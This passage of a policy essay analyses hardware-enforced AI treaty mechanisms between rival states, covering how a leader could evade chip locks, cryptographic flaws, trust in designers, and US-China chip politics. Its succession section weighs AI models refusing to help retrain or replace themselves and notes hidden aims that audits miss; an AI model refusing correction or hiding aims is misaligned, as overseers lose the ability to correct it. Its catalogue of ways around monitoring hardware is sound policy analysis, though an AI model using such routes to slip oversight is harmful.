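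The states could lock the leader's assets at once and destroy them only after an investigation. An honest mistake would then leave the leader without its data centres for a few days. But if the rival had faked the evidence in order to attack, those few days might give it enough time to do so.

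## Whether a growing leader could disable the mechanism

Even if every lock, sensor and licence works when the two states install it, the leader's AI could improve for five years while the hardware around its chips stays the same. By then the leader may have better tools for breaking the mechanism than the designers had for building it, or may no longer need anything the mechanism controls.

The table lists the main ways out. The times are rough and assume that the leader has prepared.

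| Way out | How visible it is | How long it takes | What the rival could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the enclosures | Low for a few chips, higher for thousands | Weeks to years | Inspect a sample, or drop its own restraint |
| Find a flaw in the software or cryptography | Very low until the leader uses it | Hours, once found | Move to a backup scheme |
| Use the flaw and veto the repair | The veto is public, the reason for it is not | Until the rules expire | Leave the agreement, if its own chips allow |
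| Make unguarded chips | High for new factories, low for hidden stocks | Months to years | Cut off supplies, catch up or strike |
| Need less compute | Almost none | Gradual | Press for a lower cap |
| Train an unrestrained successor | Low on hidden chips | Weeks to months | Demand an inspection |
| Use weapons that AI has already designed | Low for software, higher for missiles | Hours to years | Build defences, if it knows what is coming |
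| Retake pledged assets | Obvious | Hours | Have the holder destroy them first |

### Breaking the enclosure

Anyone with physical access can cheaply defeat some of the secure processors on sale today. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues bypassed Intel and AMD protections by placing a $50 device between a processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. With stolen keys, they could also undermine the attestations of Nvidia's AI chips, so an operator could claim protections that were not in place.

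Intel and AMD do not promise that their processors will stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither attack had to get through a sealed enclosure like the one proposed for FlexHEG. The results are therefore weak evidence against FlexHEG, but strong evidence against using today's protected processors to restrain the state that owns the building. Aarne and Petrie expected such weaknesses because chipmakers hurry to market and their customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

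The number of chips matters as much as the strength of each enclosure. Aarne and Petrie point out that getting around limits on AI development would mean compromising a large number of chips. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips, and a skilled worker needs a week to open one enclosure without destroying the chip. A thousand workers would need almost two years, and one of them might reveal the effort. If AI-designed tools cut the time per enclosure to an hour, the same workers would finish in two and a half weeks. If one attempt in ten destroyed the chip, the leader would still have 90,000.

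Inspectors could catch slow, secret tampering by examining a random sample of chips, if the tampering leaves marks they can recognise. A software attack leaves no physical marks and can work on every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the system to be secure against attacks that need no physical intrusion, but only resistant to physical ones.

### Flaws in the cryptography

FlexHEG chips would rely on digital signatures to recognise a genuine ruleset or licence. A leader that could forge its rival's signature could approve its own rules without opening the chips' enclosures.

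AI has already weakened one signature scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future standard, that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK-512 was meant to take about $2^{128}$ steps to break. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, says the attack takes no more than $2^{108}$ steps, about a million times fewer, and speculatively as few as $2^{81}$. The attack on HAWK-512 is still impractical, and no production system used HAWK, but a chip with HAWK built in would suddenly have lost much of its safety margin.

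In November, Anthropic announced a result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards for resisting quantum computers, including the signature standard ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who reviewed the work, an attack based on the result would need a large quantum computer and far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, and does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

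### What the refuted hypothesis means for signatures

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination of values for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as $2^{\varepsilon n}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

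OpenAI and Anthropic found methods that beat this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant that the $O$ hides, it is still 0.75 when $n$ is $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. The constant delays the benefit much further. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every choice only above $10^{10000}$ variables.

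This matters for signatures because a computer can check one quickly, so anyone could in principle rewrite the search for a forgery as a 3-SAT puzzle. For large enough keys, the new methods would then beat trying every possibility. But a puzzle for a real signature would have far fewer than $10^{10000}$ variables, so nobody can use the refutation to forge one.

It also does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer could solve every puzzle of this kind in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size. Brunner and colleagues argue that an older, weaker hypothesis is still plausible. Under this hypothesis, no method solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

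The refutation does remove one reason to think that certain attacks could not exist. Many current signatures use elliptic curves, and the best general attacks on these had taken exponential time on ordinary computers. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum then published a slightly faster kind of attack. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive a similar attack on some lattice problems, but the method would start to help only at sizes that the resulting text calls astronomical.

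A "subexponential" attack may still be impractical. RSA, another common signature scheme, has faced subexponential attacks for decades, and its users have coped by using longer keys. Designers of treaty chips should worry more about a flaw in the particular scheme they choose, like the one in HAWK.

A scheme now in use may already have such a flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) infers that the problem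 lies in elliptic curves. Calling elliptic-curve signatures safe would be unwise until the details are public.

### Keeping a flaw secret and blocking the repair

The December warning also shows how one state could learn of a flaw before its rival. The companies told the American government privately, and the public statement did not identify the affected systems. CIRG says Anthropic shared its separate lattice result with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before CIRG published its assessment. Such delays normally protect users by giving engineers time to prepare repairs, but under a treaty they would also give one side time to use the flaw.

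A state might keep a flaw secret for much longer. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015 or earlier. This is speculation, based partly on which methods the agency approved that year. But a state that found a way around treaty chips would have a clear motive to hide it.

The leader could then veto any update that closed the gap. It could hide its motive by demanding more testing, which would sound reasonable because an update to security software always carries some risk. Once the approvers signed a repair, anyone could study it to find the flaw and exploit it on chips that still had the old rules.

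CIRG recommends combining cryptographic schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one of them. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) favours hash-based schemes as an alternative to lattices, but also runs a company whose technology uses hash-based schemes. If a chip accepted a ruleset only with both a lattice signature and a hash-based one, a forger would have to break both. The states could also agree in advance to accept either signature alone for a narrow emergency repair, but then a forger who had broken one scheme could issue a false repair.

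Some of this protection has to be built into the chip from the start. The NSA warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection might need costly replacement, and the owner of a sealed treaty chip could not simply open it to install a better part.

### Unguarded chips and better algorithms

The leader could make new chips without guards instead of tampering with the guarded ones. This should be quicker than introducing guarded chips, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, because it doesn't require designing a new enclosure.

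Rapid growth makes the old chips less of a constraint. Suppose the leader has 1,000,000 guarded chips, its rival has 200,000, and the leader makes enough chips to double its total every year. If it stops fitting guards, then after $t$ years it has

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (2^t - 1)$$

unguarded chips. These match the rival's present stock after about three months and the leader's own guarded stock after a year. If the leader's total doubled only every three years, it would need more than nine months to match the rival. A treaty that limited the growth of each side's stock would therefore also lengthen the warning.

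New chip factories are hard to hide, and the leader would probably still need foreign suppliers, who could refuse to help. Changing what an existing factory makes would be less obvious. Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring factories, but they would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and they accept that small amounts of computing would escape the system. They expect these gaps to be too small to affect control of the most powerful models.

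Better algorithms could make a small gap in chip tracking important. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In the earlier example, 20,000 missing chips would take almost five months to do $10^{26}$ calculations. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. If the compute needed halved every four months instead, training would take just over two days.

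The leader breaks no rule by discovering a better algorithm, and satellites can't detect the discovery. To keep capabilities from rising, the states would have to halve the compute cap each time the compute needed for a given capability halved. The leader would have to sign each reduction, even though it would probably gain most by refusing.

Progress may already have sped up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company and does not show that algorithms, chip factories or ways of breaking enclosures are improving twice as fast. Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed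 up. A foreign government trying to judge how long it had left would, like METR's readers, lack much of the best evidence.

### The succession problem

The leader may also get around treaty-following AI and AI enforcers by replacing a restrained system with one that lacks the restraint. The restrained system could help with this without breaking a rule on the battlefield, since it may only have to write training software, prepare data or fix a bug for its successor.

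One answer is for each model to refuse to help build an unrestrained one. The first model would have two rules: respect the treaty, and help build a new model only if that model will follow both rules. If the second model follows them, it will help build a third only if the third will too, and so on. The restraint could in principle survive any number of generations, even after people stopped understanding how the newest models worked.

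The chain depends on each model recognising when its work will contribute to an unrestrained successor, which is difficult if the leader divides the project among many agents. Each model must also be able to tell whether a more capable model has the restraint, but existing auditing tools often fail to find hidden aims even in fairly small models.

Small errors also accumulate. If each new generation has a 95 percent chance of inheriting the restraint intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Ten generations take two and a half years if a new one appears every three months. At 99 percent per generation, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent.

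The leader's engineers could also do the work themselves, or use an old model from before the treaty. The refusal helps only as much as it slows them down. If building a successor takes six months with the best AI and eighteen months without it, the refusal gives the rival up to a year of extra warning, as long as the rival notices the project. This delay should grow as AI takes over more research, and shrink if the leader has stored a good unrestrained model.

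This conflicts with keeping AI correctable. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, and that preserves their ability to do so even as it builds new systems. AI safety researchers want this because the first attempt to give an AI good aims may fail. The chain of refusals requires nearly the opposite, because it works only if the makers cannot get help removing one of the AI's aims.

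Suppose the leader discovers that its model misreads the treaty and treats any research on medical isotopes as work on nuclear weapons, so engineers want to retrain it. The model may be unable to distinguish an honest repair from an attempt to weaken the restraint. If it helps with both, the rival has no protection, but if it refuses both, its makers can't correct the mistake.

The conflict is milder if the model only declines to help. It would not lie to its makers, sabotage their work or resist being switched off, so they could still correct it by other means. They could use the same means to remove the restraint, and retraining a model to stop refusing is inexpensive. To prevent this, the states would have to secure the weights against retraining, and the promise would again depend on the hardware.

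A better compromise may be to let either state shut the model down, but require both to approve any retraining. Shutting down a restrained model does not create an unrestrained one, so the leader could still act alone in an emergency. The model could still be corrected, but the rival could demand concessions before approving an urgent repair. The leader might also be tempted to keep using a faulty model if its economy depended on it.

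### Weapons and assets beyond the locks

Locking the leader's chips can't take away designs that its AI has already produced. Once AI has designed the leader's weapons, the leader could break the treaty, lose all its AI, and still keep the weapons.

The remaining delay depends on the weapon. The leader could launch a finished cyberattack within hours. For missiles or underwater sensors, the leader would first have to manufacture and test them and train people to use them, and spies might notice this if they recognised what they were seeing.

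The leader would have to seize chips or other assets held in escrow abroad before the holder could destroy them. An army might need days to reach a data centre that the guards could wreck in minutes. But AI-designed weapons could greatly reduce the guards' advantage, for example by disabling their communications and the destruction system at the same time. An attack on a neutral host would at least be obvious, and might turn other countries against the leader while they could still act.

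### How much warning is enough

Most of these mechanisms can delay a leader that tries to escape its promise and give its rival a chance to notice, but they can't make the promise permanent. How much the delay helps depends on what the rival can do before the leader escapes.

Let $E$ be the time from the start of an escape until the leader has a decisive advantage, $D$ the time until the rival detects it, and $R$ the time the rival needs to respond effectively. The warning is long enough if

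$$E - D \geq R$$

Suppose an escape takes 18 months, and the rival detects it after four and needs 12 more to rebuild its deterrent, leaving two months to spare. If AI halves the time needed to escape, the rival gets only five months' warning. Even instant detection would give it only nine of the 12 months it needs, so better inspection can't solve the problem.

The rival might also respond faster, especially if it has good AI. But governments still have to agree on what the evidence means, and submarines take time to build. A rival can shorten its response time by preparing in peacetime, for instance by keeping a reserve of unguarded chips under joint seal or extra missile launchers in storage. The leader might see such preparations as the rival's own attempt to escape the mechanism.

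A warning is useless if the rival can no longer respond effectively, which is a serious weakness of sovereignty guarantees. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the warning would come while the rival could still catch up or fight.

The opening example, with a prize worth 10 and a war that costs each side 1, shows roughly how evenly matched the two sides must be. If the leader's chance of winning is $p$, it expects $10p - 1$ from war, so it prefers an even split, worth 5, as long as $p$ is no more than 60 percent. Below that level, the threat of war protects the rival even without a lock. At 90 percent, the leader would gain 3 by breaking the agreement and fighting, and a warning would only let the rival know when it was about to lose.

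### Whether temporary protection would do

Patell and Guest point out that a rival may need protection only until its situation improves. The rival described earlier does better to wait if its chance of being overrun is below 30 percent. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance each year of becoming safe, and the leader will certainly attack once the mechanism fails. If the mechanism lasts five years, the rival has a 33 percent chance of still being vulnerable at the end, so it fights now. If the mechanism lasts six years, the chance is 26 percent, and the rival waits. If the rival instead thinks the leader would attack with only 50 percent probability, it waits even if the mechanism lasts just three years.

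This is a strong reply when the rival has a realistic way to become safe. For example, a lagging state with nuclear weapons might use the time to hide its missiles better. The reply is much weaker for a state that falls further behind every year, because that state will be in a worse position to fight when the protection ends. The agreement should therefore specify what the rival may do with the time, such as building defences or using shared models.

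### Installing early and using several layers

Another reply is that escape would be harder if the states installed the mechanism early. They would then have records of more chips from the factory onwards, and the leader would have less time to build up a secret stock.

But early hardware must withstand later attackers. An enclosure built in 2027 might be attacked with tools that AI designed in 2032, and software updates can't make it physically stronger. Replacing the hardware regularly would help, and chips stop being useful for the most advanced work after a few years anyway. The states would need to agree on a better enclosure for each generation, and by then the leader might be much less willing to accept one.

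Using several overlapping mechanisms should also make escape harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing enclosures made by different blocs inside one another, and think that even if security costs rose from 5 to 10 percent, this would not necessarily rule out the idea. If each of three layers independently had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year only once in a thousand years on average.

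But the layers may not be independent. If there were also a 2 percent chance each year that the leader's AI found a way past all three at once, the total risk would be about 2.1 percent a year, almost all of it from that common weakness. A fourth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce the total. The states would do better to combine chip locks with safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as human whistleblowers, assets held by several countries and a nuclear deterrent that does not rely on the leader's computers.

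## Whom rivals must trust instead

A rival that no longer has to take the leader's word must rely on the people who make and run the machinery that enforces the promise. Suppose the leader promises to stay under a training cap and seals its chips in FlexHEG enclosures to prove it. The rival then depends on six groups.

| Group | What a dishonest member could do | What the rival can do about it |
|---|---|---|
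| Designers | Leave a hidden weakness in the plans | Study the plans and question each choice |
| Factories | Make something that differs from the plans | Cut open random samples |
| Installers | Swap parts before sealing the enclosure | Watch the work |
| Key holders | Sign false rules, licences or statements | Split the keys |
| Inspectors | Overlook breaches or steal secrets | Send its own people too |
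| AI developers | Hide an aim in a model | Audit the model, though audits miss a lot |

Many of these people may work under the leader's laws. If an American company such as Nvidia designed the guarantee processor and held its keys, China would be relying on a promise from a company that Washington can give orders to, instead of a promise from Washington itself. A factory loyal to the leader could also make a small change to the processor so that it accepts a second key as well as the rival's, which would let the leader approve rules in the rival's name.

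### When trust was misplaced

More than 120 countries, though never the Soviet Union or China, bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers kept the machines in their own buildings for decades and could have taken them apart, so possessing a device is a weak safeguard by itself.

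A published design can hide a weakness too. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. It relies on two points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, which are printed in the standard. The generator holds a secret number $s$, releases most of the digits of $sQ$ as its output, and gets its next secret number from $sP$. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

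$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

so this person can multiply one output by $d$ to get the next secret number, and can then predict everything that follows. With ordinary numbers, $Q$ might be 7 and $P$ 21, so $d$ is 3. If the generator releases 35, which is 5 × 7, tripling it gives 105, which is 5 × 21. Anyone can find $d$ here by dividing 21 by 7. On an elliptic curve, the equivalent of that division was supposed to be infeasible, so the points looked innocent to everyone else.

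Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that such a $d$ could exist. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, newspapers reported that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST withdrew it. Aarne and Petrie, however, describe the NSA's role as speculation. Someone else can also take over a backdoor. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers worked out that the intruders had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with a different one, presumably because they knew the matching $d$.

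Honest work can look suspicious when its reasons are kept secret. Critics long suspected the NSA of weakening DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s, because nobody would explain how the designers had chosen some of its tables. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. The designers at IBM had known about the attack and kept it secret. Critics did have some grounds for suspicion, though, since the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key.

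Sabotage in the factory is harder still to find. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes how to alter the impurities in a random number generator modelled on Intel's so that its keys have 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128. An attacker with an ordinary computer could quickly try all of the roughly 4 billion possible keys. The altered generator would still pass its built-in self-test and standard tests of randomness. Other researchers later showed that a special imaging technique can reveal such changes, but it requires stripping the chip down, so inspectors could check samples but not the chips that go into service.

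This helps explain why American and Russian experts never agreed on a shared chip for nuclear inspections. Each side feared that the other's spies would hide something in the design. The two countries did carry out inspections with simpler equipment. For about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser have since built a prototype warhead detector around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that nobody would have sabotaged it then for a treaty that did not exist. A chip that old is far too slow to supervise a modern AI chip.

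### Open designs and justified choices

Several projects, including OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, already publish designs for secure chips or software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a treaty could build on these, and note that governments could easily increase the projects' modest funding. A rival's engineers can search a published design for flaws for as long as they like. For software and the logic of a small chip, they can sometimes prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. Nobody can produce such a proof for an enclosure, because physical security is a less developed science.

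A published design shows only what the factory was supposed to make. Inspecting random samples can help check what it did make, because a leader that wants to break a cap on training needs many compromised chips. If a factory sabotaged one in ten of 100,000 guarantee processors, inspectors who cut open 44 at random would have a 99 percent chance of including a bad one. If they recognised the sabotage only one time in ten, they would need to open about 460 for the same chance of detecting it, which is less than half a percent of the total. They would have to choose the samples after the factory had finished, and watch the other processors until installers sealed them in.

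Engineers from rival states could guard against weaknesses in the design itself by working on it together and justifying every choice to each other. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the other side would have asked where $P$ and $Q$ came from. The designers could then have derived the points from a number nobody controls, such as the digits of pi, or from a random number to which each side contributed a part.

Aarne and Petrie think this would make a hidden weakness much more difficult to introduce. But the designers of DES had a good reason for their choice and withheld it, because explaining it would have revealed the attack they were guarding against. The leader could be in the same position if its AI had discovered attacks unknown to anyone else. The leader could then refuse to explain an honest choice, or give a plausible reason for a choice it knew how to exploit.

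Joint design also takes time. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology and replace it later. Existing security features would be awkward to share, because chipmakers often build them into proprietary systems. So the rival would rely on the weakest version during the early years, when it might have the most reason to consider a preventive war.

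### Dividing the device between enemies

Rivals that can't agree on one trusted design could each supply part of it. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, everything passes through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. If their outputs differ, the device locks down.

Suppose the leader orders a training run above the cap, and its own processor has a backdoor that approves the run. The rival's processor rejects the run, and the chip stops because the two outputs differ. To exceed the cap, the leader would also need a flaw in the rival's processor. The rival therefore has to trust mainly its own engineers and factories, as it already does for its weapons. A guarantee processor is also much simpler than an AI chip, so a state without the most advanced factories might be able to make one.

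However, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Processors could also disagree by mistake. If each pair did so only once in ten years, a data centre with 100,000 pairs would have about 27 lockdowns a day. Someone would need the power to unlock the chips, and a cheating state would try to abuse that power.

A shared flaw would defeat both processors at once. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 people separately write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Each program was very reliable, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Two blocs that implement one specification could have the same problem, especially if they use similar AI models to write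 the software. A mistake in the specification itself would affect both processors however carefully each bloc worked.

Both blocs must also trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures made by different blocs. The leader may know a secret way through its own enclosure, but it would still have to break through the rival's. Each extra enclosure would also have to let out the heat from a powerful chip.

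In Petrie and Aarne's illustration, this kind of duplication raises the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. For a data centre with $10 billion of chips, that would add $500 million. Their rough guess is that developers would accept a 10 percent increase only with strong support from political or corporate leaders.

A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips. The rival would then want to make the leader's enclosures strong. It might hide a backdoor in them, but it could do little with the backdoor if the leader kept the rival away from the chips. This works well for a passive enclosure. It is riskier if the enclosure can also destroy the chip, because the rival could hide a second trigger and use it at the start of a war. In 2024 Israel remotely detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah bought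 for its members. Aarne and Petrie rule out this approach for guarantee processors, because the bloc that made them could plant flaws that restrict the other's chips.

Countries outside both blocs could trust a divided device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude, which is a large assumption. The United States and China might secretly agree to lift the cap for themselves and keep it for everyone else, and their two processors would then give matching results.

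### American plans to track chips

Governments have so far argued about much simpler controls. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require companies to track chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the tracking was feasible.

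The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. One of those two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

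Nvidia had already moved towards tracking in 2025, when it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove where their chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the software would become mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department.

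The software estimates a chip's location from data about its server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CSET says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

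Nvidia opposes remote off-switches. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports that the company repeated that there was no kill switch when it announced the tracking software that December. An operating licence that a rival can withhold is in effect a kill switch. It would at least be openly declared, which answers the complaint about secret backdoors, but hackers might still be able to use it.

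These measures could help the United States keep chips from its rivals, but they do not reassure those rivals about the United States. The Chip Security Act covers chips shipped abroad, and Fleet Intelligence supplies records to the American government. The United States could make a believable promise of restraint only if chips inside the country were also checked and Beijing could verify the results.

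### China's response and the H20

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down this way.

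The next day, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, asked in the title of a commentary how it could trust Nvidia, and called on the company to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. But the manufacturer's denial was unlikely to settle the matter, because it is very hard to prove that a complicated, proprietary chip has no hidden features. In August, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked some suppliers to pause work on it.

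Sales have not recovered. By December 2026, Faisal reports, Nvidia had stopped selling the more powerful H200 to China, even though the US government still allowed some sales, and had told investors to expect no revenue there. In the previous quarter, though, it had made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips.

China may have had other motives, since fewer Nvidia sales help Chinese chipmakers. The dispute still shows how easily one state's plan to control chips can make another suspect the chips it has already bought. It is much weaker evidence of how China would react to a device that its own engineers helped design and that restricted American chips equally.

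### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xi urged that AI remain under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

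The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would include sharing methods for testing AI models. At a New York dinner where Bessent also spoke, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations and for both countries to manage their differences, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

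After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise would be one of the hardest to check with a device, because an officer who approves every target without looking leaves much the same record as one who thinks carefully. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit.

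An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, and shared testing methods might give engineers from both countries practice working together. Neither would let one government verify what the other was doing with its chips.

### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to use any agreement to catch up. They argue that China intends to cheat and that it gains from slowing everyone down because it is behind in AI models and chips. They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector who counts equipment would see no change.

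They are right about this, though it matters much less for a cap on the size of training runs than for promises about how a state will use its AI. They are also right that the United States would lose more than China from a slowdown. The promise would be valuable to China because of that loss, so the question is whether Americans would get enough safety in return.

Their historical evidence is less one-sided than they suggest. They point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act. This counts against treaties that rely on governments to punish violations, but it also supports using chips that stop automatically.

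A harder objection to answer is that arms control let dishonest states learn about the systems it was supposed to limit. Joint design would have the same effect, because Chinese engineers would learn exactly how the locks on Chinese chips worked. An open design works only if a lock can stay secure when its owner knows how it works. Cryptographers have long experience designing codes that meet this condition, but engineers have much less experience designing physical enclosures that meet it when a government might attack them.

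Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. They admit that existing controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with lying about the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that Western control over key technologies will last five to ten years. If so, denial could give the United States more time, but a rival that expects to fall behind during those years would still have the same reason to attack early.

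### Whether moving trust helps

Sceptics can argue that machinery only moves trust from a government to the six groups in the table at the start, and may add new ways to fail. Suppose each group has an independent 5 percent chance of betraying the rival, and a single betrayal defeats the system. The chance that none of the six betrays it is $0.95^6$, or about 74 percent. A rival that was 80 percent confident in the leader's promise would have been safer relying on that promise alone.

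Supporters can reply that the rival doesn't have to rely on one person or company at each point. If each bloc supplied its own designer, factory, installer, key holder, inspector and developer, and a betrayal succeeded only when both members of a pair were dishonest, the chance of failure at each point would fall from 5 percent to 0.05², or 0.25 percent. The whole system would then be sound about 98.5 percent of the time. A further 1 percent chance at each point of a flaw that defeats both blocs would reduce this to about 93 percent, still far above the 74 percent for a system with one party at each point. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides can disagree so sharply about whether moving trust makes things worse or much better, since the answer depends on whether enemies duplicate each other's work at every point.

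Another advantage of the device is that the rival can cut open guarantee processors this year, while it is still strong enough to walk away from the deal. It can't examine the intentions of a government that will take office in 2032, and even the present leaders may not know what they will want once they are dominant. The inspection shows only the device's condition on that day, though, so the rival must still worry about later tampering.

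Dividing trust works better for a cap on calculations than for an AI that has to judge who started a war. The cap relies on simple arithmetic. Two processors that add the same numbers should always agree, so a disagreement is evidence of a fault or of cheating. But two AI enforcers, one from each bloc, could honestly disagree about whether a power cut was an attack. If they had to agree before acting, the leader's enforcer could protect the leader by claiming to be unsure, and hidden aims in an AI model are hard to find.

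Nobody has yet built the divided device, even for simple parts. The tracking tools now in use come from one American company and supply evidence to one government. The sceptics are right about these tools, because China would have to trust the company, the government or both.
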